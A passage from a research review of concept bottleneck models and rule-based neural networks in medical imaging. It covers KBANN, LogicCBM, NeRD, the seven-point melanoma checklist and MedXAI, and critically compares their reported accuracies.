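| yes | yes | 8 | 2 | 0.88 |
| yes | no | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| no | yes | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| no | no | 0 | −6 | 0.002 |

With the same weights and a bias of 2, either finding alone would give 0.88, and the unit would compute OR. Training adjusts weights and biases in small steps, so it can move a unit from "both findings" toward "either finding", or shrink a weight until the condition no longer matters. KBANN also adds inputs that are not in the rules, with weights close to zero, so that training can add missing conditions.

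The translation makes the rules stronger than their IF-THEN form. A unit stays off unless one of its rules applies, so a nodule without spicules would count as benign, although the IF-THEN rule leaves that case undecided.

In Towell and Shavlik's main test, the network had to detect promoters, short stretches of DNA that precede genes, in sequences of 57 letters. A colleague had derived 14 rules from the biological literature. One rule requires a promoter to have both a contact region and a certain conformation, and others list the letter patterns that count as each. The rules were so strict that they classified all 106 sequences in the data as non-promoters, although 53 contained promoters.

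The most accurate method in the comparison, KBANN, started from the same rules and refined them through training. Vidal's *Combining Inductive and Analytical Learning* reports that it made 4 errors in 106 sequences, against 8 for an ordinary network. KBANN also needed only about 15 training examples to come within five percentage points of the error rate it reached with 80, while the ordinary network needed more than 50. When Towell and Shavlik kept KBANN's structure but replaced its starting weights with random ones, it did worse on new sequences, so the structure alone did not account for the gain.

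KBANN lost its advantage with more data on a second task, which was to find the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out. The 23 expert rules recognised 40% of one kind of boundary and 3% of the other. KBANN was about 20 percentage points better than an ordinary network when examples were few, but about two points worse with the largest training set, of roughly 2,400 examples. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the rules may have kept the network from reaching a quite different and better solution.

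### Getting the revised rules back

A trained KBANN network stores the revised knowledge as weights, which an expert cannot easily read. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) therefore describes a third step, which turns the weights back into rules. Towell and Shavlik report that the extracted rules were nearly as accurate as the network and better than rules produced by methods that edit symbolic rules directly.

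The names in the extracted rules can be misleading. KBANN's training examples label only whether a sequence is a promoter, not intermediate conclusions such as "contact", so the unit named "contact" can come to represent something else. In Koh and colleagues' joint model with a small λ, the concept outputs similarly drifted from their clinical meanings.

Extraction also works on networks that began without rules. In *From MLPs to Logic* (2026), Alsowail, Ho and Mackie trained an ordinary network on 30 measurements from breast tumours and fitted a decision tree to its answers. They turned the tree's branches into 14 rules and built a new network that could use only those rules. The original network was 94% accurate and the 14 rules 89%. Deleting three harmful rules raised the rules' accuracy to 92%, and a final set of four rules also reached 92%. On a diabetes dataset, eight rules reached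 73%, against 77% for the original network.

The rules describe the rebuilt network exactly but the original only approximately, because the tree merely imitates the original's outputs. A hospital that wants to rely on the rules would have to use the rebuilt network and accept the loss of accuracy.

### Concept models that write their own rules

Three systems from 2023 and 2024 add rule learning to models that predict concepts. They differ mainly in when they produce a rule.

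Logic explained networks produce rules after training. As Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, in *LogicCBMs*, describe the method, it converts the concepts to yes-or-no values and builds a truth table from the trained network's answers. Suppose the network answers "malignant" in two rows of the table, one for spiculated homogeneous nodules and one for grainy nodules with necrosis. Each row becomes an AND, and an OR joins them:

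IF (spiculated AND homogeneous) OR (grainy AND necrosis) THEN malignant.

The deep concept reasoner builds a separate rule for each case. A neural network determines from the case whether the rule includes each concept, includes its negation, or leaves it out. The model then evaluates the rule on the predicted concepts to get the label. A doctor can read the rule for one patient, but the next patient may get a different one, so there is no complete list of rules to check in advance.

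Concept-based memory reasoning keeps such a list. It learns a fixed number of rules and stores them in a memory. For each case, a neural network called the selector picks one rule, and the model applies it to the predicted concepts. People can read every stored rule before the model is used and add their own. However, adding a rule does not guarantee that the model will apply it, because the selector may choose a different rule for a case that the expert's rule covers.

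The selector can also make much of the decision itself. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026) tested memory reasoning on photographs of 50 kinds of animal with only nine concepts, such as stripes and flippers. Accuracy rose from 74.1% with one rule per kind of animal to 96.5% with two rules to choose from. Nine concepts do not separate 50 animals well, but the selector also sees the photograph, so most of the gain probably came from information in the photograph that reached the label through the choice of rule. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that the selector, which their own models also use, is a black box.

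### Why long AND rules break

An AND rule fails if any one of its conditions fails. Suppose a patient has every finding in a rule, and each concept detector is right 95% of the time, independently of the others. If the rule has ten conditions, all the detectors are right for about 60% of such patients (0.95¹⁰), and if it has thirty, for about 21%. For the other patients the rule fails, although it is correct and nearly all the detectors are right.

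Rules that count conditions are more tolerant. If the rule required at least eight of the ten findings, it would apply to 99% of these patients. One of the expert rules in Towell and Shavlik's DNA task works this way, requiring certain letters in at least six of ten positions. A weighted sum, which most CBMs use to predict the label, is also tolerant because one wrong concept changes only one term. However, a looser rule also applies to more patients who lack the full pattern.

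De Santis and colleagues compared AND rules with weighted sums on several sets of photographs. The table gives the percentage of correct labels. For memory reasoning and the weighted sums with a selector, it shows the best result from runs with one to five rules or sums to choose from.

| Dataset | Concepts | Memory reasoning | Deep concept reasoner | One weighted sum per class | Weighted sums with a selector |
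|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 animals, few concepts | 9 | 96.6 | 96.6 | 74.2 | 97.3 |
| 50 animals, all concepts | 85 | 96.6 | 26.0 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| 200 birds, few concepts | 22 | 61.0 | 61.5 | 54.6 | 69.1 |
| 200 birds, all concepts | 112 | 0.6 | 19.8 | 68.6 | 70.5 |
| CIFAR-10 objects | over 100 | 13.6 | 17.2 | 81.5 | 85.7 |

Random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time on the birds and 10% on the ten kinds of object, so memory reasoning had learned almost nothing usable there. Using more concepts reduced the accuracy of both rule-based systems on the birds, even though more concepts should give a model more information.

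To isolate the effect, De Santis and colleagues retrained every model on random subsets of the bird and object concepts. As the number of concepts grew, the rule-based models became less accurate and the weighted-sum models became more accurate. De Santis and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing chance that at least one condition in a rule is wrong. Simple arithmetic supports this explanation. If a rule used all 112 bird concepts and each detector was independently right 95% of the time, all would be right in only 0.3% of cases.

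Memory reasoning was still 96.6% accurate with 85 animal concepts, so the number of concepts cannot be the whole explanation. The length of the learned rules and the accuracy of the detectors must also matter. The training method may matter too, because each model's label predictor was trained on the correct concept values and received the detectors' mistakes only during testing. Training therefore did not push it towards short rules or reliably detected concepts.

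The same arithmetic applies to expert rules. The rule for green metallic sweat bees in Mirhaji and colleagues' test has four conditions, and at 95% accuracy per detector, all four would be right 81% of the time. Adding conditions to make a rule more precise also makes it more likely that a detector error will prevent the rule from applying.

### Combining many small rules

Newer systems learn many rules rather than relying on a single long one. They give each rule a weight for every possible label and add up the weights of the rules that apply.

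*Learning Concept-Driven Logical Rules for Interpretable and Generalizable Medical Image Classification* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents the Concept Rule Learner, which first rounds each predicted concept to yes or no. This limits leakage, because a yes or no carries less stray information than a probability. The values then pass through two layers of 256 nodes, some computing AND and others OR. Each connection into a node is either present or absent, so the connections can be read as a rule. The last layer adds up the weights.

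Training cannot adjust a connection that is only present or absent, so the model also keeps a version in which each connection has a strength w between 0 and 1. In this version, an AND node multiplies one factor per concept:

1 − w × (1 − n),

where n is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. With w = 0, the factor is always 1 and the concept has no influence. With w = 1, an absent concept makes the whole product 0, as in a true AND. If ten absent concepts each have w = 0.5, the product is about 0.001, which would leave training with almost no slope to follow. Gao and colleagues therefore pass the product x through the function 1/(1 − ln x), which raises this value to 0.13. A penalty on the strengths favours simpler rules.

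The model was trained to tell benign from malignant skin conditions in the Fitzpatrick17k collection, using 48 concepts that dermatologists had labelled. It was then tested, without retraining, on Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI). F1 here accounts for errors on both diagnoses.

| Model | Accuracy, Fitzpatrick17k | Accuracy, DDI | F1, Fitzpatrick17k | F1, DDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 76.4 | 62.4 | 76.3 | 57.5 |
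| CBM with yes-or-no concepts | 73.5 | 63.8 | 73.4 | 57.0 |
| Deep concept reasoner | 75.1 | 62.2 | 75.0 | 57.5 |
| Concept Rule Learner | 76.0 | 73.5 | 75.9 | 63.4 |

On familiar data, the learned rules recovered most of the accuracy lost by rounding the concepts. On the new images, the Concept Rule Learner was 9.2 percentage points more accurate than the best of the six other models in the study, which reached 64.3%.

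The F1 scores make this result less impressive. The model's accuracy fell by only 2.5 points on the new images, but its F1 fell by 12.5. This gap suggests that one diagnosis is much more common in DDI and that the model does better on it. If three quarters of the images were benign, for instance, a model that always answered "benign" would be 75% accurate but miss every malignant case. The Concept Rule Learner still had the highest F1, by 3.8 points. One conference reviewer objected that Gao and colleagues used a single outside dataset, which is too little to support a broad claim, and did not test the model's parts separately.

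LogicCBM, by Vemuri and colleagues, keeps every rule short by limiting it to two concepts. Two yes-or-no concepts have four combinations, and a rule can be true or false for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. They include AND, OR, IF-THEN and exclusive OR, which is true when exactly one of the two concepts is present. For each pair of concepts, the model computes a smooth version of each of the 16 rules and learns which one to use. If a and b are the predicted values of the concepts, exclusive OR becomes a + b − 2ab.

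On the 200 bird species, LogicCBM was 81.1% accurate, compared with 75.2% for an ordinary CBM. It was also more accurate on the 50 animals (90.0% against 88.8%) and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object (68.5% against 55.4%). The two models were equally accurate on a collection of over 500 kinds of scene. The choice of rules mattered a great deal. When Vemuri and colleagues removed IF-THEN, exclusive OR and the other less common operations, leaving eight, LogicCBM's accuracy on the birds fell to 63.3%, well below the ordinary CBM's.

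They also tested whether LogicCBM finds the right rule when one exists. They generated pictures of simple shapes according to known rules, such as "either a sphere or a cone, but not both". LogicCBM recovered all three rules they report and made no errors. The deep concept reasoner made errors in 0.4 to 1.7% of cases. It also needed longer rules, because it can use only AND, OR and NOT.

The learned rules are harder to trust for the bird photographs, which have no such known rules to compare them with. Pairing the concepts at random worked as well as learning which to pair, so many different sets of rules must fit the data about equally well. High accuracy therefore does not show that the learned rules are ones a bird expert would recognise. One learned rule for the grasshopper sparrow is that either its main colour is grey or its belly is olive, but not both. Another, for the ringed kingfisher,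 is "IF the wings are spotted THEN the upper parts are black". An IF-THEN statement is true whenever its IF part is false, so this rule is true of every bird without spotted wings. If the rule has a positive weight for "kingfisher", it counts as evidence for a kingfisher in all of those birds.

### From rules to a written reason

A list of weighted rules can still be long, and a doctor usually wants the reasons for one diagnosis. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *NeRD*, use rules to teach a language model that can read images to write such reasons. They begin by learning rules with a LogicCBM. For each training image, they then prepare a text in four steps:

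1. Keep the rules for the correct diagnosis that are true of this image.
2. Join the rules with AND, convert them to clauses and delete duplicates.
3. In each clause, keep only what is true of the image. "Exudate OR erythema" becomes "erythema" if the skin is red but not weeping.
4. List the findings that are present, then the relevant ones that are absent, then the diagnosis.

The third step also removes statements that follow from others. For example, if the image shows a typical pigment network, the text omits that the network is not atypical. The language model trains on these texts and learns to write similar ones for new images. Its texts mention six concepts on average, while the CBMs in the comparison score all 28 or 32.

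Its diagnoses were about as accurate as those of the other models. On 395 test images of possible melanoma, it was right 80.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for the best standard CBM and 81.8% for a network without concepts. On 644 images from Fitzpatrick17k, the three models' accuracies were within one percentage point of each other.

Yang and colleagues also asked experts with dermatology training (three for the melanoma dataset and two for Fitzpatrick17k) to judge the reasons. Each expert read texts about eight cases, written in four ways, without seeing the images or knowing which method had produced which text. They then rated how likely the lesion was to be malignant or, for the melanoma dataset, to be a melanoma. A correct answer scored 2 if confident and 1 if less confident, a wrong answer scored −2 or −1 in the same way, and "uncertain" scored 0.

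| Text given to the experts | Melanoma dataset | Fitzpatrick17k |
|---|---|---|
| NeRD | 1.17 | 0.94 |
| NeRD with one or two findings removed | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| All recorded findings | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| WISE, which selects findings with decision trees | 0.83 | 0.25 |

A short, well-chosen list seems to have helped the experts more than a complete one, and removing a finding or two from NeRD's list made it less useful. But the study was small, with two experts rating eight cases each, so every Fitzpatrick17k score is an average of 16 ratings. NeRD's ratings on that dataset add up to only two points more than the full list's, a difference that a single changed rating could produce.

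The design also favoured NeRD. The texts described training images using findings that people had recorded, and step 1 had selected the rules using the correct diagnosis. A text made to support the correct diagnosis should lead a reader to it, whereas the full list of findings was not chosen for that purpose. The experts therefore tested whether NeRD picks persuasive findings once the diagnosis is known. They did not judge what the trained language model writes about a new patient, where it may support a wrong diagnosis just as persuasively.

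In a separate test that did use the model's own output, Yang and colleagues took 73 test images that the model had misdiagnosed and for which it had also stated at least one wrong finding. They corrected the findings and had the model diagnose again. This took 2.3 corrections per image and raised accuracy over the whole test set from 80.8% to 85.8%, so about 20 of the 73 diagnoses became correct. The same procedure with a CBM took 6.6 corrections per image, and about 16 of 82 diagnoses became correct. Because the researchers corrected findings only for misdiagnosed images, the test could not measure how often a correction would make a correct diagnosis wrong.

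### Learned rules beside expert rules

Learned rules usually cover the training cases better than expert rules do. The experts' promoter rules missed every promoter, which a method that learns from examples would be unlikely to do. Outside the training data, expert rules can do better. For example, the learned rule "IF smooth THEN benign" fits all ten of Utkin and colleagues' made-up nodules but does not hold for real patients. Experts can also write rules about rare findings that do not appear in a dataset.

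Readability depends more on the size and form of the rules than on who wrote them. Four rules for breast tumours are easy to check, but MYCIN's 600 expert rules were not, and a learned set can be much larger. De Santis and colleagues measured model size by counting every concept, number and operation. For the bird data with 22 concepts, two AND rules per species had about 5,600 of these elements in total, while two weighted sums per species had about 18,400. The AND rules were shorter but less accurate (61.0% against 68.4%).

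A learned rule can also look like medical knowledge when it only reflects a bias in the dataset. Suppose a hospital photographs crusted lesions mainly when a doctor already suspects cancer. A model trained on its images may learn "IF crust THEN malignant", and the rule will seem to hold in the hospital's own test images. Gao and colleagues found that their model associated crust, ulcers and visible small blood vessels with malignancy. They checked this association against the medical literature, which supports it.

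One advantage of written rules over hidden weights is that a dermatologist can read a suspicious rule and delete it. But written rules can reveal only biases that involve the named concepts. If the crust detector responds to a ruler that doctors place beside worrying lesions, the concept in the rule will still be labelled "crust". A model may even give correct labels under correct rules while its concepts have the wrong meanings, which is called a reasoning shortcut.

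Expert rules can also be biased, by the patients an expert has seen or by an outdated guideline. Combining rules with data, as KBANN did, lets each correct some of the other's errors. But training changes a rule whenever that reduces error on the training set, whether the rule was wrong or the training set was unrepresentative.

Language models are a third possible source of rules. They already supply some of the knowledge in concept models. For CIFAR-100, Vemuri and colleagues had a language model list the concepts that belong to each kind of object. Such a list works like a set of rules. If it links "apple" with "round", the concept model is trained as if every picture of an apple shows something round, even if the apple has been cut in half.

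A language model could similarly draft diagnostic rules from a written guideline for an expert to review. The expert should look above all for rules that forbid too much, since these did more harm than lenient ones when Bortolotti and colleagues tested formulas written by language models. The researchers could measure the mistakes because they knew the correct rules, but an expert reviewing rules drafted from a medical guideline has to supply the missing exceptions from experience. The expert could read the combinations of findings that a draft rule forbids and ask whether any patient could have them, which would be a more direct check than reading the rule itself.

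## Do expert rules make medical models more accurate?

Doctors used written rules long before anyone built them into neural networks, so the natural baseline for a medical rule is how well it works without a model. The seven-point checklist for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, is a well-studied example. A doctor examines a mole through a dermoscope, a lighted magnifier that shows structures beneath the skin's surface, and adds up points for seven signs:

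| Sign | Points |
|---|---|
| atypical pigment network (an irregular brown mesh) | 2 |
| blue-white veil | 2 |
| atypical blood vessels | 2 |
| irregular streaks | 1 |
| irregular dots or globules | 1 |
| irregular blotches of colour | 1 |
| regression (pale or blue-grey areas where the lesion has faded) | 1 |

A total of at least 3 makes the mole suspicious. Readers may confuse this checklist with the Glasgow system, which also has three major and four minor signs. *A Narrative Review of Current Knowledge on Cutaneous Melanoma* lists different signs for the Glasgow system, such as a change in size or bleeding.

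### From points to logic

The signs worth 2 points are the major signs and the others are the minor signs. A mole without a major sign needs three minor signs to reach 3 points. A mole with one major sign has 2 points already, so any other sign is enough. The score is therefore equivalent to this rule:

IF (a major sign AND any other sign) OR three minor signs THEN suspicious.

Of the 128 possible combinations of seven yes-or-no signs, only 14 score below 3 points. Eleven of these have no major sign and at most two minor ones, and the other three have one major sign and no minor ones. To use the rule in an output layer or a training penalty, a developer can split it at each OR into 19 short IF-THEN rules: 3 for pairs of major signs, 12 for pairs of a major and a minor sign, and 4 for sets of three minor signs.

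In the rule's consequent, "suspicious" means that a doctor should consider removing the mole and having a laboratory examine it, not that the mole is a melanoma. Changing the consequent to "THEN melanoma" would turn reasonable advice into a rule that is often false.

### How well the checklist works without a model

Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that reach the threshold, and specificity is the share of benign moles that stay below it. Both have varied a lot between studies.

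| Study | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developers' own 342 lesions | 3 | 95% | 75% |
| Ten years of high-risk patients | 3 | 62% | 97% |
| Eight dermatologists, 300 images | 3 | 77.9% | 85.6% (monitored moles) |
| The same dermatologists and images | 1 | 87.8% | 74.5% (monitored moles) |

The developers' figures are probably too favourable, because they had derived the scores from 196 of the same 342 lesions. The second row comes from *Seven-point checklist for dermatoscopy* (2010), which followed 688 people at increased risk of melanoma. Regular screening found 127 melanomas, many of them early, and 48 scored fewer than 3 points. Doctors removed those 48 because of other information, such as the mole's history or a change since the last visit. A model given a single photograph has none of that information. The specificity of 97% is also uncertain, because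 the study counted moles that did not change during follow-up as benign without examining them in a laboratory.

The same study casts doubt on the point values. Regression and streaks score 1 point each and atypical blood vessels score 2, but each of the three roughly tripled the odds of melanoma.

The last two rows come from *Seven-point checklist of dermoscopy revisited* (Argenziano, 2011), which used images of 100 melanomas, 100 benign moles that doctors had removed and 100 that they had only monitored. With the threshold lowered to 1, any one sign is enough, so the rule becomes an OR of the seven signs. This caught about 10 more melanomas per 100 but also recommended removing 11 more of the 100 monitored moles. If a clinic saw 50 such moles for every melanoma, it would remove about 56 extra moles for each extra melanoma it found. Whether the revised rule is better depends on how a doctor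 weighs a missed cancer against unnecessary surgery.

If the rule ended in "THEN melanoma", it would be false for most of the benign moles that were removed, because the checklist recommended removing 60.3% of them at the standard threshold. Removed moles are also the difficult cases in which a doctor would most want help from a model.

The revised checklist also performs poorly on very small melanomas. In *Dermoscopy of Small Diameter Melanomas with the Diagnostic Feasibility of Selected Algorithms*, it detected 98% of melanomas over 5 mm across but only 60% of a group of very small ones. The checklist's limits are typical of such methods. Carrera, Marchetti and colleagues (2016), in *Validity and Reliability of Dermoscopic Criteria Used to Differentiate Nevi From Melanoma*, compared six of them on 477 lesions and found similar, modest accuracy for all six. None had a specificity above 59.4%,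 and the readers often disagreed about which signs were present.

Researchers can use a concept model to apply the checklist automatically. *Interpreting Mechanisms of Prediction for Skin Cancer Diagnosis Using Multi-Task Learning* (Coppola, 2020) describes a network that predicts both the signs and the diagnosis. Applying the checklist to the predicted signs gives an "inferred" diagnosis, which researchers can compare with the network's direct one. This baseline takes almost no extra work once a model predicts the seven signs. Without it, researchers cannot tell whether a model that combines rules and learning is better than the rule alone.

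### What counts as clinical knowledge

Recent studies use "clinical knowledge" to mean quite different things, often not logical rules. In *Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pang, Ke and colleagues (2024) used rankings. They showed a pathologist 50 images of white blood cells, ten of each of five types, and asked whether each of 11 concepts was of high, middle or low importance for recognising each type. Granule colour, for example, is highly important for recognising an eosinophil, a cell with red granules, but cell shape is not.

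During training, Pang and colleagues removed one concept at a time by setting its values to zero, then measured how much the predicted probability of the cell type changed. They added a penalty to the usual CBM loss:

- for a concept of high importance, 1 − change
- for a concept of low importance, the change itself.

Suppose the model gives "eosinophil" a probability of 0.90, which falls to 0.50 without granule colour and to 0.89 without cell shape. The penalties are 0.60 for granule colour and 0.01 for cell shape, so training pushes the model to rely more on colour. The penalty ignores the direction of the change, so a model could also satisfy it by treating red granules as evidence against an eosinophil. Only the ordinary label loss discourages this. The ranking does not rule out any combination of concepts and label.

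*Towards Multi-dimensional Explanation Alignment for Medical Classification* (Hu, Lai and colleagues, 2024) presents Med-MICN, a system in which no expert writes the rules. The language model GPT-4V lists the concepts, and a second model labels them in the images. Med-MICN then learns a rule for each diagnosis. A rule for COVID-19 on a lung scan might require ground-glass opacities (hazy patches) and no lobar consolidation (a lobe filled with fluid or other material). A loss term penalises the rule's wrong answers, but a separate layer makes the final diagnosis from the image features and the concept features, so the final diagnosis can differ from the rule's.

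*MedXAI* (Urooj, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to published medical criteria. One of its tasks was to grade diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, from 0 to 4. Doctors grade it by looking for lesions such as haemorrhages and exudates (deposits that leak from blood vessels). MedXAI detects these lesions, and a "knowledge branch" predicts the grade from the detections, clinical guidelines and facts such as the patient's demographics. This branch consists of boosted decision trees, which learn from data how to combine their inputs. An image network makes its own predictions, and a larger decision tree chooses which branch to use at each step.

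### Familiar data

Pang and colleagues found almost no benefit when the test images came from the same source as the training images. They tried six network designs on both blood cell and skin images. The table gives the average F1 over the six designs.

| Test images | Source | CBM | CBM with ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, PBC | same as training | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Blood cells, Scirep | different | 70.9 | 73.9 |
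| Blood cells, RaabinWBC | different | 47.1 | 51.9 |
| Skin, Fitzpatrick17k | same as training | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| Skin, DDI | different | 55.0 | 57.8 |

The blood cell model had no room to improve on familiar images. The skin model did, but gained only half a point.

In *Concept-induced Graph Perception Model for Interpretable Diagnosis*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues later compared an ordinary CBM with ICK-CBM, their name for what appears to be Pang and colleagues' method. They report accuracy and AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

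| Images | CBM, accuracy | ICK-CBM, accuracy | CBM, AUC | ICK-CBM, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moles and melanomas (Derm7pt) | 82.2 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 81.1 |
| Skin (Fitzpatrick17k) | 78.1 | 79.5 | 72.5 | 72.3 |
| Breast ultrasound (BrEaST) | 74.9 | 51.0 | 75.4 | 60.9 |

The clinical ranking raised accuracy slightly on both sets of skin images, but AUC did not improve on either. A better cut-off between the diagnoses can raise accuracy without changing AUC, even if the model is no better at recognizing disease. On the ultrasound images, the model with clinical knowledge was right only about half the time. That dataset had just 254 usable images, so the result may be due more to unstable training than to the clinical knowledge. Derm7pt includes labels for all seven signs of the checklist, but the comparison does not include the checklist itself.

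Med-MICN seems to show larger gains. Hu and colleagues trained versions with and without its two extra losses, one for concepts and one for rules. The table compares their accuracy with that of a plain network of the same type (ResNet-50).

| Dataset | Plain network | Neither loss | Concept loss | Rule loss | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung CT (COVID-CT) | 81.4 | 82.2 | 83.1 | 81.4 | 84.8 |
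| Skin (DDI) | 77.3 | 78.0 | 79.5 | 78.8 | 81.8 |
| Chest x-rays | 75.6 | 68.6 | 72.3 | 70.0 | 78.4 |
| Skin (Fitzpatrick17k) | 80.8 | 78.3 | 79.8 | 80.8 | 82.8 |

The rule loss by itself made little difference and slightly reduced accuracy on the lung scans. Adding it to the concept loss raised accuracy by 1.7 to 6.1 points. The largest gain was on chest x-rays, where the model with neither loss was 7 points worse than the plain network, presumably because of the layers Med-MICN adds. Part of this gain only offset that deficit, and the complete model was only 2.7 points better than the plain network.

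Some of these differences also amount to very few patients. The lung scan percentages fit a test set of 118 images, in which case adding the rule loss to the concept loss led the model to classify two more scans correctly. And since Med-MICN learns its rules from data, even a reliable gain would not show that expert rules help. NeRD, which also learns its rules, was about as accurate as models without rules.

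### Images from another hospital or device

Expert knowledge should matter more when images change, because a red granule remains a sign of an eosinophil under another microscope. Pang and colleagues' results fit this expectation. The ranking raised F1 by an average of 3.0 points on Scirep and 4.8 on RaabinWBC, which contain cells with different stains, photographed with different equipment. It also raised F1 by an average of 2.8 points on the unfamiliar skin images in DDI. All six designs improved on all three datasets. Many of these 18 gains were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, but gains in every comparison would be unlikely if the ranking had no effect, even though the comparisons share data and so are not independent.

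Pang and colleagues also tested whether the clinical content mattered, since removing concepts during training might help any model by keeping it from relying too much on one of them. They repeated the blood cell experiment with random interference in place of the pathologist's knowledge. On Scirep, F1 was 66.3 without knowledge, 67.4 with the random version and 70.5 with the pathologist's ranking. On RaabinWBC, the scores were 54.5, 52.7 and 58.4. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that clinical knowledge itself improved a model, but it comes from one pathologist, one network design and one type of image.

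One conference reviewer also noted that Pang and colleagues had compared their method only with a basic CBM, although several stronger ones existed. Another asked why they had not simply constrained the weights that connect concepts to diagnoses. Pang and colleagues replied that such constraints work well mainly when the label is a weighted sum of the concepts, and that removing a concept works with any label predictor.

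Gao and colleagues' Concept Rule Learner, which uses no expert rules, also improved F1 on DDI. Better results on new images can therefore come from a simpler or more restricted model as well as from medical knowledge.

Urooj and colleagues trained retinopathy models on three collections of eye photographs and tested them on a fourth, repeating this until each collection had been the test set. The table gives the accuracy on each test collection.

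| Test collection | Image network | Knowledge branch | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS | 50.1 | 60.7 | 53.1 |
| EyePACS | 69.4 | 68.5 | 74.8 |
| Messidor | 58.1 | 58.7 | 68.3 |
| Messidor-2 | 67.1 | 67.7 | 75.6 |

The combined model averaged 68.0% accuracy, compared with 61.2% for the image network and 65.5% for the best competing method. On APTOS, however, the knowledge branch alone was 7.6 points more accurate than the combined model.

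The knowledge branch had a larger advantage over the image network when the training data were less varied. When Urooj and colleagues trained on one collection and tested on the other three, the image network averaged 50.7%, the knowledge branch 62.3% and the combination 63.6%. The knowledge branch led the network by about 12 points, compared with about 3 points after training on three collections. Combining the two added only 1.3 points to the knowledge branch's average.

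But the comparison mixes the effect of the medical rules with two other differences. The lesion detector was trained on its own set of images in which people had marked the lesions, so the knowledge branch benefited from labels that the image network never received. The knowledge branch also used a different learning method. In another test, with four lesion types as the only inputs, accuracy on APTOS ranged from 77.3% with logistic regression to 84.7% with boosted trees, so the learning method alone made a difference of about 7 points. A fairer test would give two systems the same lesion detections and learning method, but give only one of them the grading rules.

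Adding more medical knowledge did not always help either. When Urooj and colleagues added measurements of the retinal veins, such as how much the veins twist, accuracy fell from 84.7% to 72.5%. They suggest that these measurements vary too much between image sources.

### Rare diagnoses

A network has few examples of a rare diagnosis to learn from, but an expert can describe the diagnosis in a sentence. The two most severe grades of retinopathy, 3 and 4, are rare in the data. MedXAI raised F1 from 45.2 to 50.1 for grade 3 and from 51.8 to 57.3 for grade 4. Urooj and colleagues describe this as an improvement of over 10%, which is the relative gain. The absolute gains are 4.9 and 5.5 points.

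A month later, *XAI-MeD* (Urooj, Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) presented an extended version of the system. It reports the same starting scores and the same average accuracy across eye collections, but its F1 scores for the two rare grades are 56.0 and 62.4. Adding the earlier percentages, 10.8 and 10.6, to the starting scores as if they were points gives almost exactly these results, so the lower figures from *MedXAI* are more likely to be right.

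The second task concerned epilepsy. Before surgery, doctors need to find where in the brain seizures start. A type of MRI scan records activity across the brain at rest, and software separates each patient's recording into more than 110 components, of which only about five come from the place where seizures start. MedXAI's knowledge branch describes each component by four features, including the number of active clusters and whether the activity extends into the brain's fluid-filled spaces.

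| Method | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Components left for expert review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image network | 46.1% | 48.9% | 10 |
| Expert knowledge only | 75.0% | 79.5% | 43 |
| Combined | 84.6% | 89.7% | 18 |

The image network is a poor baseline because it had only learned to separate noise from brain activity. Urooj and colleagues also balanced the training set with artificial examples of the rare components, but only for the knowledge branch. Expert knowledge alone is a more informative baseline. Adding learning to it raised accuracy and sensitivity by about 10 points each and left an expert less than half as many components to review. The combined system was also 87.5% accurate on patients from a second hospital, without retraining.

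### Few labels, and predictions other than a diagnosis

The clearest gains with few labels come from outside medical imaging. Konstantinov and Utkin's rule for digits and KBANN's rules for DNA sequences both helped most when few examples had labels. Pang et al., Hu et al. and Urooj et al. each trained on datasets of a fixed size, so their results do not show how many labelled patients a rule could replace. MedXAI's knowledge branch had a larger advantage after training on a single collection, which also suggests that rules help more when there is less labelled data, but both the number and the variety of images changed in that test.

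Beyond diagnosis, Kirpichenko and colleagues' concept models predict survival, and other concept models from 2025 estimate how much a treatment would help a particular patient. Neither type includes expert rules yet. Many useful rules for these models would compare quantities rather than exclude combinations of findings. For example, a rule might require the predicted risk of death to be at least as high with spicules as without them, much like Seo and colleagues' rule about blood pressure.

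### When a wrong constraint raises accuracy

Constraining the weights directly, as the reviewer of Pang and colleagues suggested, can make a model look better for the wrong reason. In *Measuring What Matters*, for example, a sign constraint helped only until a person corrected the concepts. The test used pictures of two types of made-up robots, with their body parts as the concepts. The researchers invented the rule that determines a robot's type, so they knew the true weight of every concept.

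The constrained concept was whether a robot has knees. Its true weight is negative, but the researchers required it to be zero or positive, as a mistaken expert might. An expert could easily make this mistake because both types of robot can have knees and the detector could not recognise them.

During training, the constrained model was 91.5% accurate and the unconstrained one was 93.0% accurate, a small enough difference that a developer might well accept the constraint. On new robots, the false constraint even helped at first because it stopped the model from using a detector that produced only noise.

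But knees were also the concept that most often needed correction, so the constrained model gained little accuracy when a person supplied the true values. In one version of the task, the same corrections raised the unconstrained model's accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%. A doctor using the constrained model could correct a finding and see almost no change in the diagnosis. If the model had been tested only on its automatic predictions, the constraint would have looked like a success for expert knowledge.

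A concept list is also a form of expert knowledge, and it can be incomplete. In another version of the task, the list covered only the six of the ten foot types that appeared in the training sample. With every listed concept corrected, the CBM correctly classified 92% of the robots with those feet but only 77% of the others. Its overall accuracy was 85.7%, below the 88% of an ordinary network that used no concepts. Urooj and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in XAI-MeD, whose fixed rules cannot fully cover rare cases that its experts did not anticipate.

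## Do concepts and rules help people rely on a model correctly?

Most of these accuracy figures describe a model working alone. In a clinic, a doctor sees the model's diagnosis and decides whether to accept it. Concepts and rules could improve that decision even if they don't change the model's accuracy.

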